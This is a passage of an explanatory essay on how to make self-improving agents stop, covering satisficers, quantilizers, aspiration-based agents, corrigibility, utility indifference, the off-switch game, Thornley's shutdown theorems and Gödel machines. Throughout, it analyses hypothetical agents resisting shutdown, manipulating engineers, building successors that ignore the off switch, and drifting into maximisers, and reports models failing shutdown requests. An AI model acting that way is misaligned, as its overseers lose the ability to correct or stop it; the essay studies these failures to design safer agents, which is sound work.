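The first three steps show that the satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser, but not that it will become one, because it is indifferent between any two options that reach the threshold. One commenter asked why a satisficer whose expected utility was already high enough would change anything. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would satisfy the requirement, whereas remaining a satisficer might not, since an agent content to stay as it was would never get anything done. This answer is reasonable for an agent still short of its threshold but poor for one that has reached its target, which is the case that matters for stopping.

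Such an agent's behaviour depends on how it chooses among acceptable options, which Armstrong's definition doesn't specify. If it prefers the option that changes least, it will leave itself alone. If it takes the first acceptable option it finds, it is more likely to rewrite itself when doing so is easy. If it picks at random, the outcome depends on how often it chooses. Suppose one in every thousand acceptable changes to the coding agent would make it a maximiser. The chance that it picks at least one of them is about 18% over 200 rounds and 86% over 2,000. A maximiser has no general reason to change back, so the chance that an indifferent agent ends up as one can approach certainty if it keeps choosing for long enough. Ending the loop at the target would prevent this, but the agent would then stop because the loop had ended, not because it was a satisficer.

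A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has a positive reason to rewrite itself. Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, and she is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses them. A satisficer accepts the 9, so before the toss her expected winnings are (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and get 10, for expected winnings of (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can therefore meet her threshold by rewriting herself as a maximiser.

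The example depends on Sally making one decision at a time. If she could choose a whole plan in advance, she could plan to refuse the first prize. Even if she can't, she only needs to raise her threshold to 10 during the show. So the example gives a satisficer a reason to change how it decides, but a full conversion is only one of the changes that would work.

Other commenters objected to the definition. A threshold on expected utility allows absurd gambles, because one chance in 10^100 of making 10^101 paperclips is worth ten paperclips on average and so meets the threshold. One commenter preferred an agent whose utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, which would have no reason to make more. Armstrong replied that this is a maximiser with a bounded utility function. Such an agent has the problem of Bostrom's paperclip counter. An agent required never to let its expected utility fall below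 the threshold in future could comply by blinding itself as soon as it reached the threshold, because no new evidence could then lower its estimate.

Armstrong's argument thus supports a weaker claim than the one in his title, namely that a satisficer has no built-in reason to remain one and sometimes has a reason to change. A designer who wants it to stop must specify what it should do when several options are good enough.

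### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that part at random in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it tends towards choosing the best action in the distribution.

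Suppose the company has a list of 1,000 edits that its engineers are equally likely to make to the agent, and one of these edits would secretly cause a disaster. An edit drawn at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the disastrous one. A maximiser picks the edit with the highest predicted score, so it is certain to pick the disastrous edit if that edit scores highest, perhaps because it disables a slow safety check. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 edits with the highest predicted scores, so its chance of disaster is at most 1 in 100.

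The general bound follows from one inequality. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Here D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it. If costs are never negative, and c is the expected cost of an action drawn from D, then

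expected cost = Σ Q(a) × cost(a) ≤ Σ D(a) × cost(a) / q = c/q

Nobody needs to know which actions are costly. The designers need only trust that the base distribution is safe on average.

The bound requires hidden effects to be mainly harmful, or at least limited in how good they can be. Carey shows that if hidden harms are limited and hidden benefits are not, either plain optimisation or plain imitation gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. A related post, *When to use quantilization*, adds that the designers must have captured everything important either in the utility function or in the demonstrations that the base distribution comes from.

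Carey also tried the method on three simple control tasks and games, with human demonstrations as the base. Each had a reward that an agent could exploit. In one, a simulated robot meant to hop forwards earned its reward for leaning forwards, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat full optimisation in all three tasks, but only a quantilizer with q = 0.01 in the hopping task did much better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

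The bound covers a single choice, whereas a self-improvement loop makes many. Suppose the loop generates a large number of changes, keeps the best tenth and trains the next version to propose changes like those. Each round's output distribution then becomes the base for the next round. Write D₀ for the original base and D₁, D₂ and so on for the distributions that follow. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

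D₁(a) ≤ D₀(a)/q

D₂(a) ≤ D₁(a)/q ≤ D₀(a)/q²

and, after n rounds, Dₙ(a) ≤ D₀(a)/qⁿ. If the cost of each action stays the same, the expected cost of an action drawn after n rounds is at most c/qⁿ. With q = 0.1 and c = 0.001, this quickly becomes useless.

| Round | Share of the original base still in use | Bound if each output becomes the next base | Bound if the base stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
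| 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.01 |

Since no edit has a cost above 1, a bound of 1 rules nothing out. The worst case can also occur, because if the ranking stays the same, three rounds leave only the highest-scoring of the 1,000 edits, and the quantilizer becomes a maximiser over the original list.

In the last column, the loop returns to the engineers' original distribution every round. Its total expected cost over three rounds is at most 0.03. But the original distribution may no longer be safe, or even make sense, once the agent has changed. Engineers who know how to edit version 1 may have little idea what an ordinary edit to version 50 looks like.

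A quantilizer might also replace its own decision rule. MIRI's summary suggests that it can avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser, because such an act may be very unlikely under the base distribution. If the act has a one-in-a-million probability under the base, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of performing it. But engineers often write optimising programs, so the act might be more likely under a base drawn from their behaviour. If the base shifts each round, the upper bound also rises tenfold each time. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent.

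Agents that optimise their targets less strongly may also be impractical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, expects them to lose too much performance to be worthwhile as a safety measure, because they plan less well everywhere, including where full optimisation would be harmless. A developer who accepted this loss at first would be under pressure to lower q, and *Embedded Agency* warns that doing so may seem to keep improving results until the system suddenly fails.

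### Aiming at a value

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his colleagues have developed agents that try to hit a given target, called an aspiration. The aspiration is a single number or a range for the expected total of some quantity, such as a score.

At each step, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from there. If the aspiration lies between them, the agent looks for an action, or a random mixture of actions, whose expected total equals the aspiration. For example, suppose one plan has an expected total of 90, another has 98, and the aspiration is 95. The agent can take the second plan with probability 5/8 and the first with probability 3/8, because 5/8 × 98 + 3/8 × 90 = 95.

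The agent then adjusts its aspiration to what happens. One way is to keep the aspiration at the same relative position within the range that is still achievable. Suppose a change is equally likely to turn out badly or well. If it turns out badly, the agent can still reach any expected score from 84 to 100. If it turns out well, the range is 96 to 100. The range before the change is the average of these two, 90 to 100, and an aspiration of 95 lies in the middle. After the change, the agent aims for the middle of the new range, which is 92 after bad luck and 98 after good luck, so the average is still 95. The same reasoning applies at every step, which proves that the expected total equals the original aspiration if that aspiration is achievable and the agent's model of the world is accurate.

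Such an agent doesn't seek ever more certainty, as the broom does. If its aspiration is a 97% chance of reaching the 95% target, a round that would raise the chance to 98% overshoots the aspiration. Usually many mixtures of actions meet the aspiration. Armstrong's satisficer leaves the choice among acceptable options open, but here the designers can have the agent choose by other criteria, such as how predictable its behaviour is or how little it alters its surroundings.

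However, the guarantee applies to an average, and single runs can end well above or below it. In the example, good luck leads the agent to aim at 98. An average of 95 may suit a factory's output, but it is no protection if the system's capability must never exceed 95.

The proof also assumes that the agent follows the same decision rule throughout. If rewriting that rule is one of the actions in the agent's model, the proof doesn't rule it out. The plan with an expected score of 98 might consist of building a maximiser, and the agent could choose it with probability 5/8 and achieve the right average. If the model contains no such action, the proof doesn't cover what happens when the agent gets the chance to rewrite its rule. The basic design calculates the highest achievable total at every step, so a small edit could make the agent pursue that total. Extra criteria might count against building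 a maximiser, but nobody has proved that an aspiration-based agent would keep both its aspiration and those criteria through repeated changes to itself.

*Embedded Agency* notes that existing formal results on agents that trust their future selves cover only limited kinds of decision procedure, such as satisficers that aim for a threshold. A similar result may be possible for agents with aspirations. It would show that such an agent can approve a successor that decides the same way, but a further argument would be needed to show that the agent must reject a successor that maximises.

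## An agent asked to switch off

An outside order to stop doesn't require a measure of quality in advance. An engineer can watch the coding agent, decide at version 14 that it is good enough, and tell it to stop. But the agent has to obey, and an agent with almost any goal has a reason not to, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps running. Simple software can't act on that reason, but an agent that is capable enough could disable the code that listens for the order, talk the engineer out of giving it, or write a successor without that code. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current language models and found none that complied with every request to shut down.

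### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or switch it off and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report the failure. When it modifies itself or creates other agents, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

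The paper then takes up a small part of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button. Its utility function should meet five conditions:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
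5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

For a self-improving agent, the fourth condition matters most. If version 14 obeys the engineer but writes a version 15 that doesn't, version 15 will ignore her order to shut down. Suppose each rewrite has a 1% chance of losing the disposition to shut down, and no later version restores it. After 200 rewrites, there is about an 87% chance that the disposition is gone.

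Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that never has a motive to resist shutdown than penalise one for deceiving people or blocking the button. They think such penalties are generally unsatisfactory, because an agent that still has the motive will search for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover.

### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Suppose the coding agent expects a utility of 100 if it keeps working. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent will try to stop the engineer from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 500, it will try to get the engineer to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm them. A value of exactly 100 removes both motives, but the right value changes whenever the utility the agent expects from working changes.

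Armstrong's technique of utility indifference recalculates the value automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, U_N is the agent's normal utility, U_S is a utility that rewards shutting down, and a is the action the agent takes before it learns whether anybody has pressed the button. The agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses it and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

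Adding f(a) to the expected value of U_S cancels the second term and leaves E[U_N | not pressed; a]. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any utility to change the odds. Once the button is pressed, f(a) is fixed and the agent can gain only by doing what U_S rewards, so it shuts down.

However, the adjustment also compensates the agent for removing its ability to shut down. Suppose the coding agent can write either a successor that obeys the button or a slightly faster one that ignores it.

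| | Successor obeys | Successor ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 99.9 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Adjustment f | 99.9 | 1,000,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99.9 | 100 |

The agent prefers the disobedient successor by 0.1 in both cases, however large the penalty in the second row. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will not accept any loss, however small, to keep itself or its successors obedient. The LessWrong article *utility indifference* likewise concludes that a self-modifying AI of this kind will not retain its shutdown function.

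Another odd effect of the formula is that, until the button is pressed, the agent acts as if it never will be. It tries to maximise its expected normal utility given that nobody presses. In the paper's example, a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected utility given no press is then 10, so the agent builds the arm.

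The same calculation causes a problem for anyone who wants to halt a system once it is good enough. Suppose the coding agent's next rewrite is equally likely to score 90 or 96, its utility is the score, and the engineer plans to press the button at 95 or above. If she keeps to her plan, the button stays unpressed only when the score is 90. If the agent persuades her to drop the plan, the expected score is 93. The agent therefore has a reason to interfere with a shutdown order that depends on its success.

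Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might fix this second fault. They are less hopeful about the problem with successors, because the compensation that causes it is central to the technique. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference secures shutdown under certain assumptions, but one is that the agent can still obey the order whatever it did earlier. A self-improving agent could make that assumption false.

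The fourth and fifth conditions also conflict, because an agent that behaves exactly like an ordinary maximiser until the button is pressed can't give up any performance to stay obedient. But if the agent must stay obedient no matter how much performance it loses, it might spend its resources checking and rechecking that it can shut down, much as the broom keeps topping up the cauldron. The 2015 paper leaves open how much performance the agent should be willing to give up.

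### An agent that defers because it is unsure

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists uncertainty as an alternative to indifference, because an agent unsure of what people want can learn from an order to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, which it doesn't know exactly. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or press the off switch.

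Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case holds and always chooses correctly, the expected utilities are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human lets the action go ahead only when it is good. The paper proves that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

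Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and the human makes the wrong choice 30% of the time. Acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot bypasses the human. It would learn nothing from an order to stop, because it is already certain that the order would be a mistake.

Most cases lie between these two. If the human errs 30% of the time and the robot still assigns a 60% probability to +10, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (−20) = 1.8, so it still defers. If it instead assigns probability p to +10, acting is worth 30p − 20 and deferring is worth 13p − 6, so acting is better once p exceeds about 82%. A self-improving agent may well pass that threshold as it gets better at predicting what people want, or merely becomes more confident that it can.

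An agent is sometimes right to ignore the human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't make every agent extremely unsure, because an underconfident agent is ineffective, and the loss of value grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

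The original game consists of a single decision, and the robot can learn about the human's utility only from the human's choice. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself whether to stop.

### What if the agent's uncertainty is wrong?

People most need an off switch when they have made a mistake in building the agent. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the same mistake can remove the agent's reason to obey. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game.)

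In his example, a risky option is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and a safe option is worth 1. The agent usually has the correct reward function, but 10% of the time a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent thinks the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe option is worth, so the faulty agent always takes the risk. It also disobeys an order to shut down, because shutting down is worth 0 and is never the best choice under its reward function. The agent is still uncertain about what the human wants, but it never considers the possibility that the risky option is worth −50 to the human.

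The faulty agent meets the bad case 5% of the time and loses 50, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome in the game is worth more than 2, no strategy gives the human a positive expected payoff. If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe option and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. The human then gets 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

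Hard-coding works only if the agent can't avoid receiving the order. Carey shows that a simple form of utility indifference doesn't guarantee this. The agent accepts the button if bypassing it would bring a slight loss, but bypasses it for even a slight gain, perhaps from reusing the button's computing resources.

He recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify rigorously, together with an agent that has no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it. These incentives should hold even if there are errors elsewhere in the system. He thinks this is feasible but doesn't show how. The module seems a sensible precaution for the coding agent if programmers store it outside the folder that the agent can rewrite, but verifying the module would not verify the agent's incentives.

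### Why useful agents tend to care about the button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how far the difficulty extends beyond agents that maximise expected utility. He proves three theorems about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed.

The first connects preferences to actions. It assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and that it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. It also assumes that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, that shifting probability between equally good outcomes doesn't matter to it, and that it doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being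 pressed if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it prefers the opposite outcome.

The second theorem implies that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a run that is either short or long. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

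According to the third theorem, more patient agents will give up more to prevent being shut down, and people generally want patient agents. For example, a reasonably patient agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If being shut down after the first step would keep it from discovering the 101, it will give up the 50 to prevent the shutdown.

One way around the first theorem is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. An agent trained not to block the button might learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training, and still build a decoy or create versions of itself that don't respond to the button. Its dislike could also be too weak to stop it when an unusually good opportunity arose.

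Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the first theorem leaves out the most important event, a person's request that the agent stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something unpleasant it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down can change what an agent believes about the consequences of carrying on, and an agent that respects people's wishes may care whether it has defied a request. He concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only with further assumptions about how little the agent cares about people.

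This is a good objection when the request is a warning of disaster, the case that interests Thorstad. It is weaker against Carey's faulty agent, which draws the wrong conclusion from the request, and probably also when the engineer merely thinks the coding agent is good enough. Her order is then no evidence of danger, so the agent needs another reason to obey.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's second and third theorems assume that preferences are complete, meaning that any two options are either ranked or exactly equal. He suggests dropping this assumption. A person might have no preference between two careers and still have none after one of them offers an extra $100 a year. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If the careers had been exactly equal, the extra $100 would have made the person prefer the career that offered it.

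This led to a proposal for an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. Given two such runs, the coding agent would prefer the one with more repaired bugs. It would have no preference between a short run with 4 repairs and a long one with 5, or even 5,000, so it would lack the usual reason to give up repairs in order to run longer.

Thorstad describes a 2026 attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues to train such agents. The agents collect coins in a grid and can press a button that makes the game longer. Training rewards them for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they have and for choosing among the possible lengths at random. The measure of randomness, called neutrality, is

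−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

where L is the length of the game. With two possible lengths, it reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent chooses each half the time. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and coins collected relative to length.

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up reward. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 100. A perfectly neutral agent collects 50.5 coins on average, although it could collect 100 every time. It still gets the maximum usefulness score because the measure compares it only with the best result for each length. He notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of this. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on why the run might end. Indifference to length is the purpose of the design if an engineer might order the agent to stop, but it is a serious defect if the agent just needs to recharge its battery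 before finishing a job.

Gaps also complicate decisions under uncertainty. An agent that lacks a preference might still interfere with the button, since it has no reason not to. To rule this out, it needs a principle for comparing gambles over runs of different lengths. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that two plausible principles conflict when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes. The first, Independence, is that mixing the same third option into two gambles shouldn't change which is better. The second, Negative Dominance, is that a gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than some outcome of the other. The paper is about incomplete preferences in general, and further work is needed to establish whether the conflict affects agents of this kind.

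### Putting obedience ahead of the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes "corrigible progeny" among its requirements, meaning that any subagent or successor must also respect shutdown commands. The agent gets separate scores for safety and for its task, weighted so that safety comes first. The coding agent would therefore reject the successor that ignores the button, because a gain of 0.1 on the task can't make up for a loss of safety. This resolves the conflict between the fourth and fifth conditions from 2015 in favour of obedience.

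Nayebi proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of an off-switch game in which it can't observe everything. He extends the result to agents that create other agents. If the agent has learned each score to within a given error and its plans are close to optimal, the probability that it ever violates a safety requirement stays below a bound, and people still benefit on balance.

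That is the most direct answer so far to the problem of inheritance, but it depends on how accurately the agent has learned the scores. Nayebi says the main remaining challenge is learning accurate stand-ins for them, which is a matter of good data and evaluation. Self-improvement makes this harder because an agent that retrains its own weights may also change the network that calculates its safety scores, so the error measured in version 1 may not hold for version 50.

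### Would it be easier to stop the changes and keep the agent?

These results all concern switching an agent off. An engineer who is satisfied with the coding agent would rather tell it to stop modifying itself but keep fixing bugs. How the theory applies to that order has to be inferred, and some of the inferences conflict.

An order to stop improving should in one respect be easier to obey than an order to switch off, because the agent has less to lose. Suppose its work is worth 90 a day now and would be worth 96 after further improvement, and it loses 10 a day by evading either order. Evasion leaves it with 86, which is better than the 0 it gets if it is switched off but worse than the 90 it gets if it stops improving and keeps working. This advantage disappears if the order comes early, because an agent whose work is worth only 40 a day would still prefer to evade the order and get 86.

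The off-switch game applies to self-improvement with little change. The action is the agent's next rewrite of itself, and keeping the present version has a value of 0. The proof still holds if the agent keeps running its present version instead of switching off, so an agent that is unsure whether the rewrite is an improvement has the same reason to defer to the human, while one that is certain has the same reason not to.

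Restricting an agent's preferences to runs of the same length does not carry over from shutdown to stopping self-modification. Switching an agent off shortens its run, but stopping its self-modification may leave the length unchanged. The agent would then compare a run in which it keeps improving with an equally long run in which it doesn't, and prefer whichever repairs more bugs. A designer would need the agent to lack preferences between a different set of runs, perhaps those with different numbers of self-modifications. Nobody appears to have tested whether an agent can learn this.

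An order to stop self-modifying is also harder to define and check than an order to shut down. Even shutdown can be complicated, as Soares and colleagues point out, because an agent halfway through constructing a building can't safely drop everything. But an engineer can usually tell whether a computer is running. It is much less clear whether an agent has modified itself when it saves a note about a difficult bug or writes a separate program that does its job better. The agent must also refrain from changing itself for as long as it works, whereas an agent that has been switched off can no longer disobey.

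An agent that has actually stopped modifying itself no longer risks becoming less obedient with each new version. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that self-modification can remove concepts, such as deception or consent, that seem useless for a narrow task but that the agent needs to understand corrections. Without them, the agent would treat a correction as noise. The paper does not claim to have validated this in deployed systems. If the paper is right, an early order to stop self-modification would help preserve the agent's ability to respond to later orders, including an order to switch off.

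## The Gödel machine and changes that require a proof

Every time an agent rewrites itself, it risks losing something important, such as its goal or its willingness to obey. One way to limit that risk is to accept a rewrite only with a proof that it is an improvement. The classic design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

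A proof can establish how a rewrite would affect the rest of a machine's lifetime before the machine makes the change, and checking a proof takes little time. To learn the same thing by testing, the machine would have to run for the rest of its lifetime, so it could test only one rewrite.

### How the machine comes to rewrite itself

A Gödel machine is an ordinary computer with a particular initial program. The program works as follows:

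1. A problem solver deals with the outside world. It need not be good at this, so the coding agent that repairs 70 of 100 bugs would do.
2. A set of axioms describes the hardware, the initial program, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function. Including the program in its own axioms isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself. The usual utility function is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, and it takes account of the cost of all computation.
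3. A proof searcher runs alongside the problem solver and tries out small programs that write proofs. These can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of the memory now contains. They can also propose replacement code, which Schmidhuber calls the switchprog.
4. An instruction called check() compares the last line of the proof with a "target theorem". If they match and there is still time to act, it hands control to the switchprog, which may rewrite any of the software, including the axioms and the proof searcher. No other instruction can start the switchprog.

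The target theorem is an inequality:

u(switch to the new code at time t) > u(keep running the present code at time t)

The right-hand side covers everything the current code might do later, including finding a better rewrite. So it is not enough to prove that the new code repairs more bugs than the old. Suppose the coding agent repairs 90 bugs a day and has 100 days left. It has found a rewrite that would raise this to 94, and on day 10 its searcher will find one that raises it to 99.

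| Choice | First 10 days | Last 90 days | Total repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the better rewrite | 900 | 8,910 | 9,810 |
| Switch now and delete the searcher | 940 | 8,460 | 9,400 |
| Switch now and keep the searcher | 940 | 8,910 | 9,850 |

Switching now is better than waiting only if the new code keeps the searcher. In a real machine, the searcher's future findings would be unknown, but the machine only has to prove which side of the inequality is larger. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the searcher. It may be easy to prove that the speedup outweighs the short time needed to install it, whatever the exact utilities are.

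### What the optimality theorem guarantees

By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent and the machine has proved a target theorem, starting the corresponding rewrite has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because this comparison is already part of the target theorem.

"Globally optimal" here is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the initial proof searcher and the available resources. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. A machine with axioms too weak to prove any target theorem would never change, and the optimality theorem would still hold. Schmidhuber accepts that a machine that requires proofs must miss some improvements, but thinks this shouldn't worry us, because people can't do much either when no proof exists. But engineers often adopt a change without any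 proof because it did well in tests.

Consistent axioms can also be false. If an axiom wrongly states that customers report every bug, the machine can make a bad rewrite based on a valid proof. The usual utility function adds up reward signals, which reach the machine as inputs. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms raises the total reward by 3 whenever two particular bits of memory are both 1. Proving that a rewrite will set those bits to 1 more often doesn't prove that it will repair more bugs. Requiring a proof removes the risk of accepting a rewrite because of a lucky test run, but the proxy score can still differ from true quality.

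The design does protect a quality target against tampering. The machine can change its utility function only if it proves that the change is better according to the current function, so it can't adopt a bogus function that assigns huge rewards. The proof must also account for all the later rewrites that the change makes possible.

### What would make it stop?

The Gödel machine has no stopping rule. If it runs out of provable improvements, it stops changing but keeps searching for proofs, and an engineer watching it could not tell whether its latest rewrite was its last. The search ends only if the machine proves that it should replace itself with code that has no proof searcher.

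*2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) notes that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be globally optimal. Schmidhuber expects such rewrites to be unusual. In many cases the machine would only speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it tries proofs. The exception is an environment in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible, because the searcher then only wastes time.

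One of Schmidhuber's sample tasks has a natural end. The machine must prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its reward is 1/t, where t is the time it takes to produce and verify the first proof, so no rewrite can raise the reward once that proof is verified.

A designer could treat the coding agent's target in the same way, with a utility of 1 if it repairs at least 95% of bugs by a deadline and 0 otherwise. If the machine can prove that it will succeed, no rewrite can be strictly better than carrying on, because utility cannot exceed 1. A machine with true axioms will then never change itself again. This result depends on the strict inequality in the target theorem. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, which accepts any rewrite that is at least as good as carrying on. Under that version, the machine could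 go on changing itself indefinitely after it had met its target.

In practice the machine would be uncertain of success and, like the broom filling the cauldron, would accept any rewrite that provably made success more likely. A penalty for computation can halt it, but only once it has proved that the penalty for further searching would exceed the expected gain. To prove this, it must predict what a search will find before running it.

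A fee can make the proof easier. Suppose success is worth $10,000, and the utility function subtracts $400 for every further change to the repair tools. Once the machine is 97% confident of success, even a perfect change would gain only $300. The machine can then prove that deleting its searcher saves money, without knowing what the searcher might find. With a fee F and a prize V, this proof is possible once the remaining doubt is below F/V, or 4% here.

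### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that keeps its searcher has to approve a successor that will also rewrite itself on the basis of proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem at MIRI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They use the term "tiling" for agents that approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

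Suppose version 1 of an agent is considering a cleverer version 2 that uses the same axioms and the same gate. Version 1 can't work out everything version 2 will do, or it would already be as clever. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue faced a similar situation. They could not predict its moves, but they knew from its design that it was trying to win. Version 1 would have to argue from version 2's design:

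1. Version 2 will make only changes that it has proved to be good.
2. Whatever version 2 proves is true.
3. So version 2 will make only good changes.

The trouble is the second step. Let T be the theory, meaning the axioms and rules of inference, that both versions use. Version 1 needs to prove in T, for any statement φ about how good a change is, that if T proves φ then φ is true. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that T can prove this only for statements φ that it already proves. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

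1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory then proves that T doesn't prove φ.
3. If T doesn't prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T creates no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. The assumption that φ is false therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

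A theory that trusted all its own proofs would thus prove everything, including 0 = 1. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) applies this result to an agent that departs from a default action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. If the agent's theory trusts itself, the agent can prove that every action open to its successor is at least as good as the successor's default. The coding agent could then approve a successor that deleted its own tools. If the agent instead uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it faces the Löbian obstacle, meaning that it can't justify the second step and this argument won't let it approve even an obviously safe rewrite.

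The problem remains for real computers, which have limited time and memory. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with such limits.

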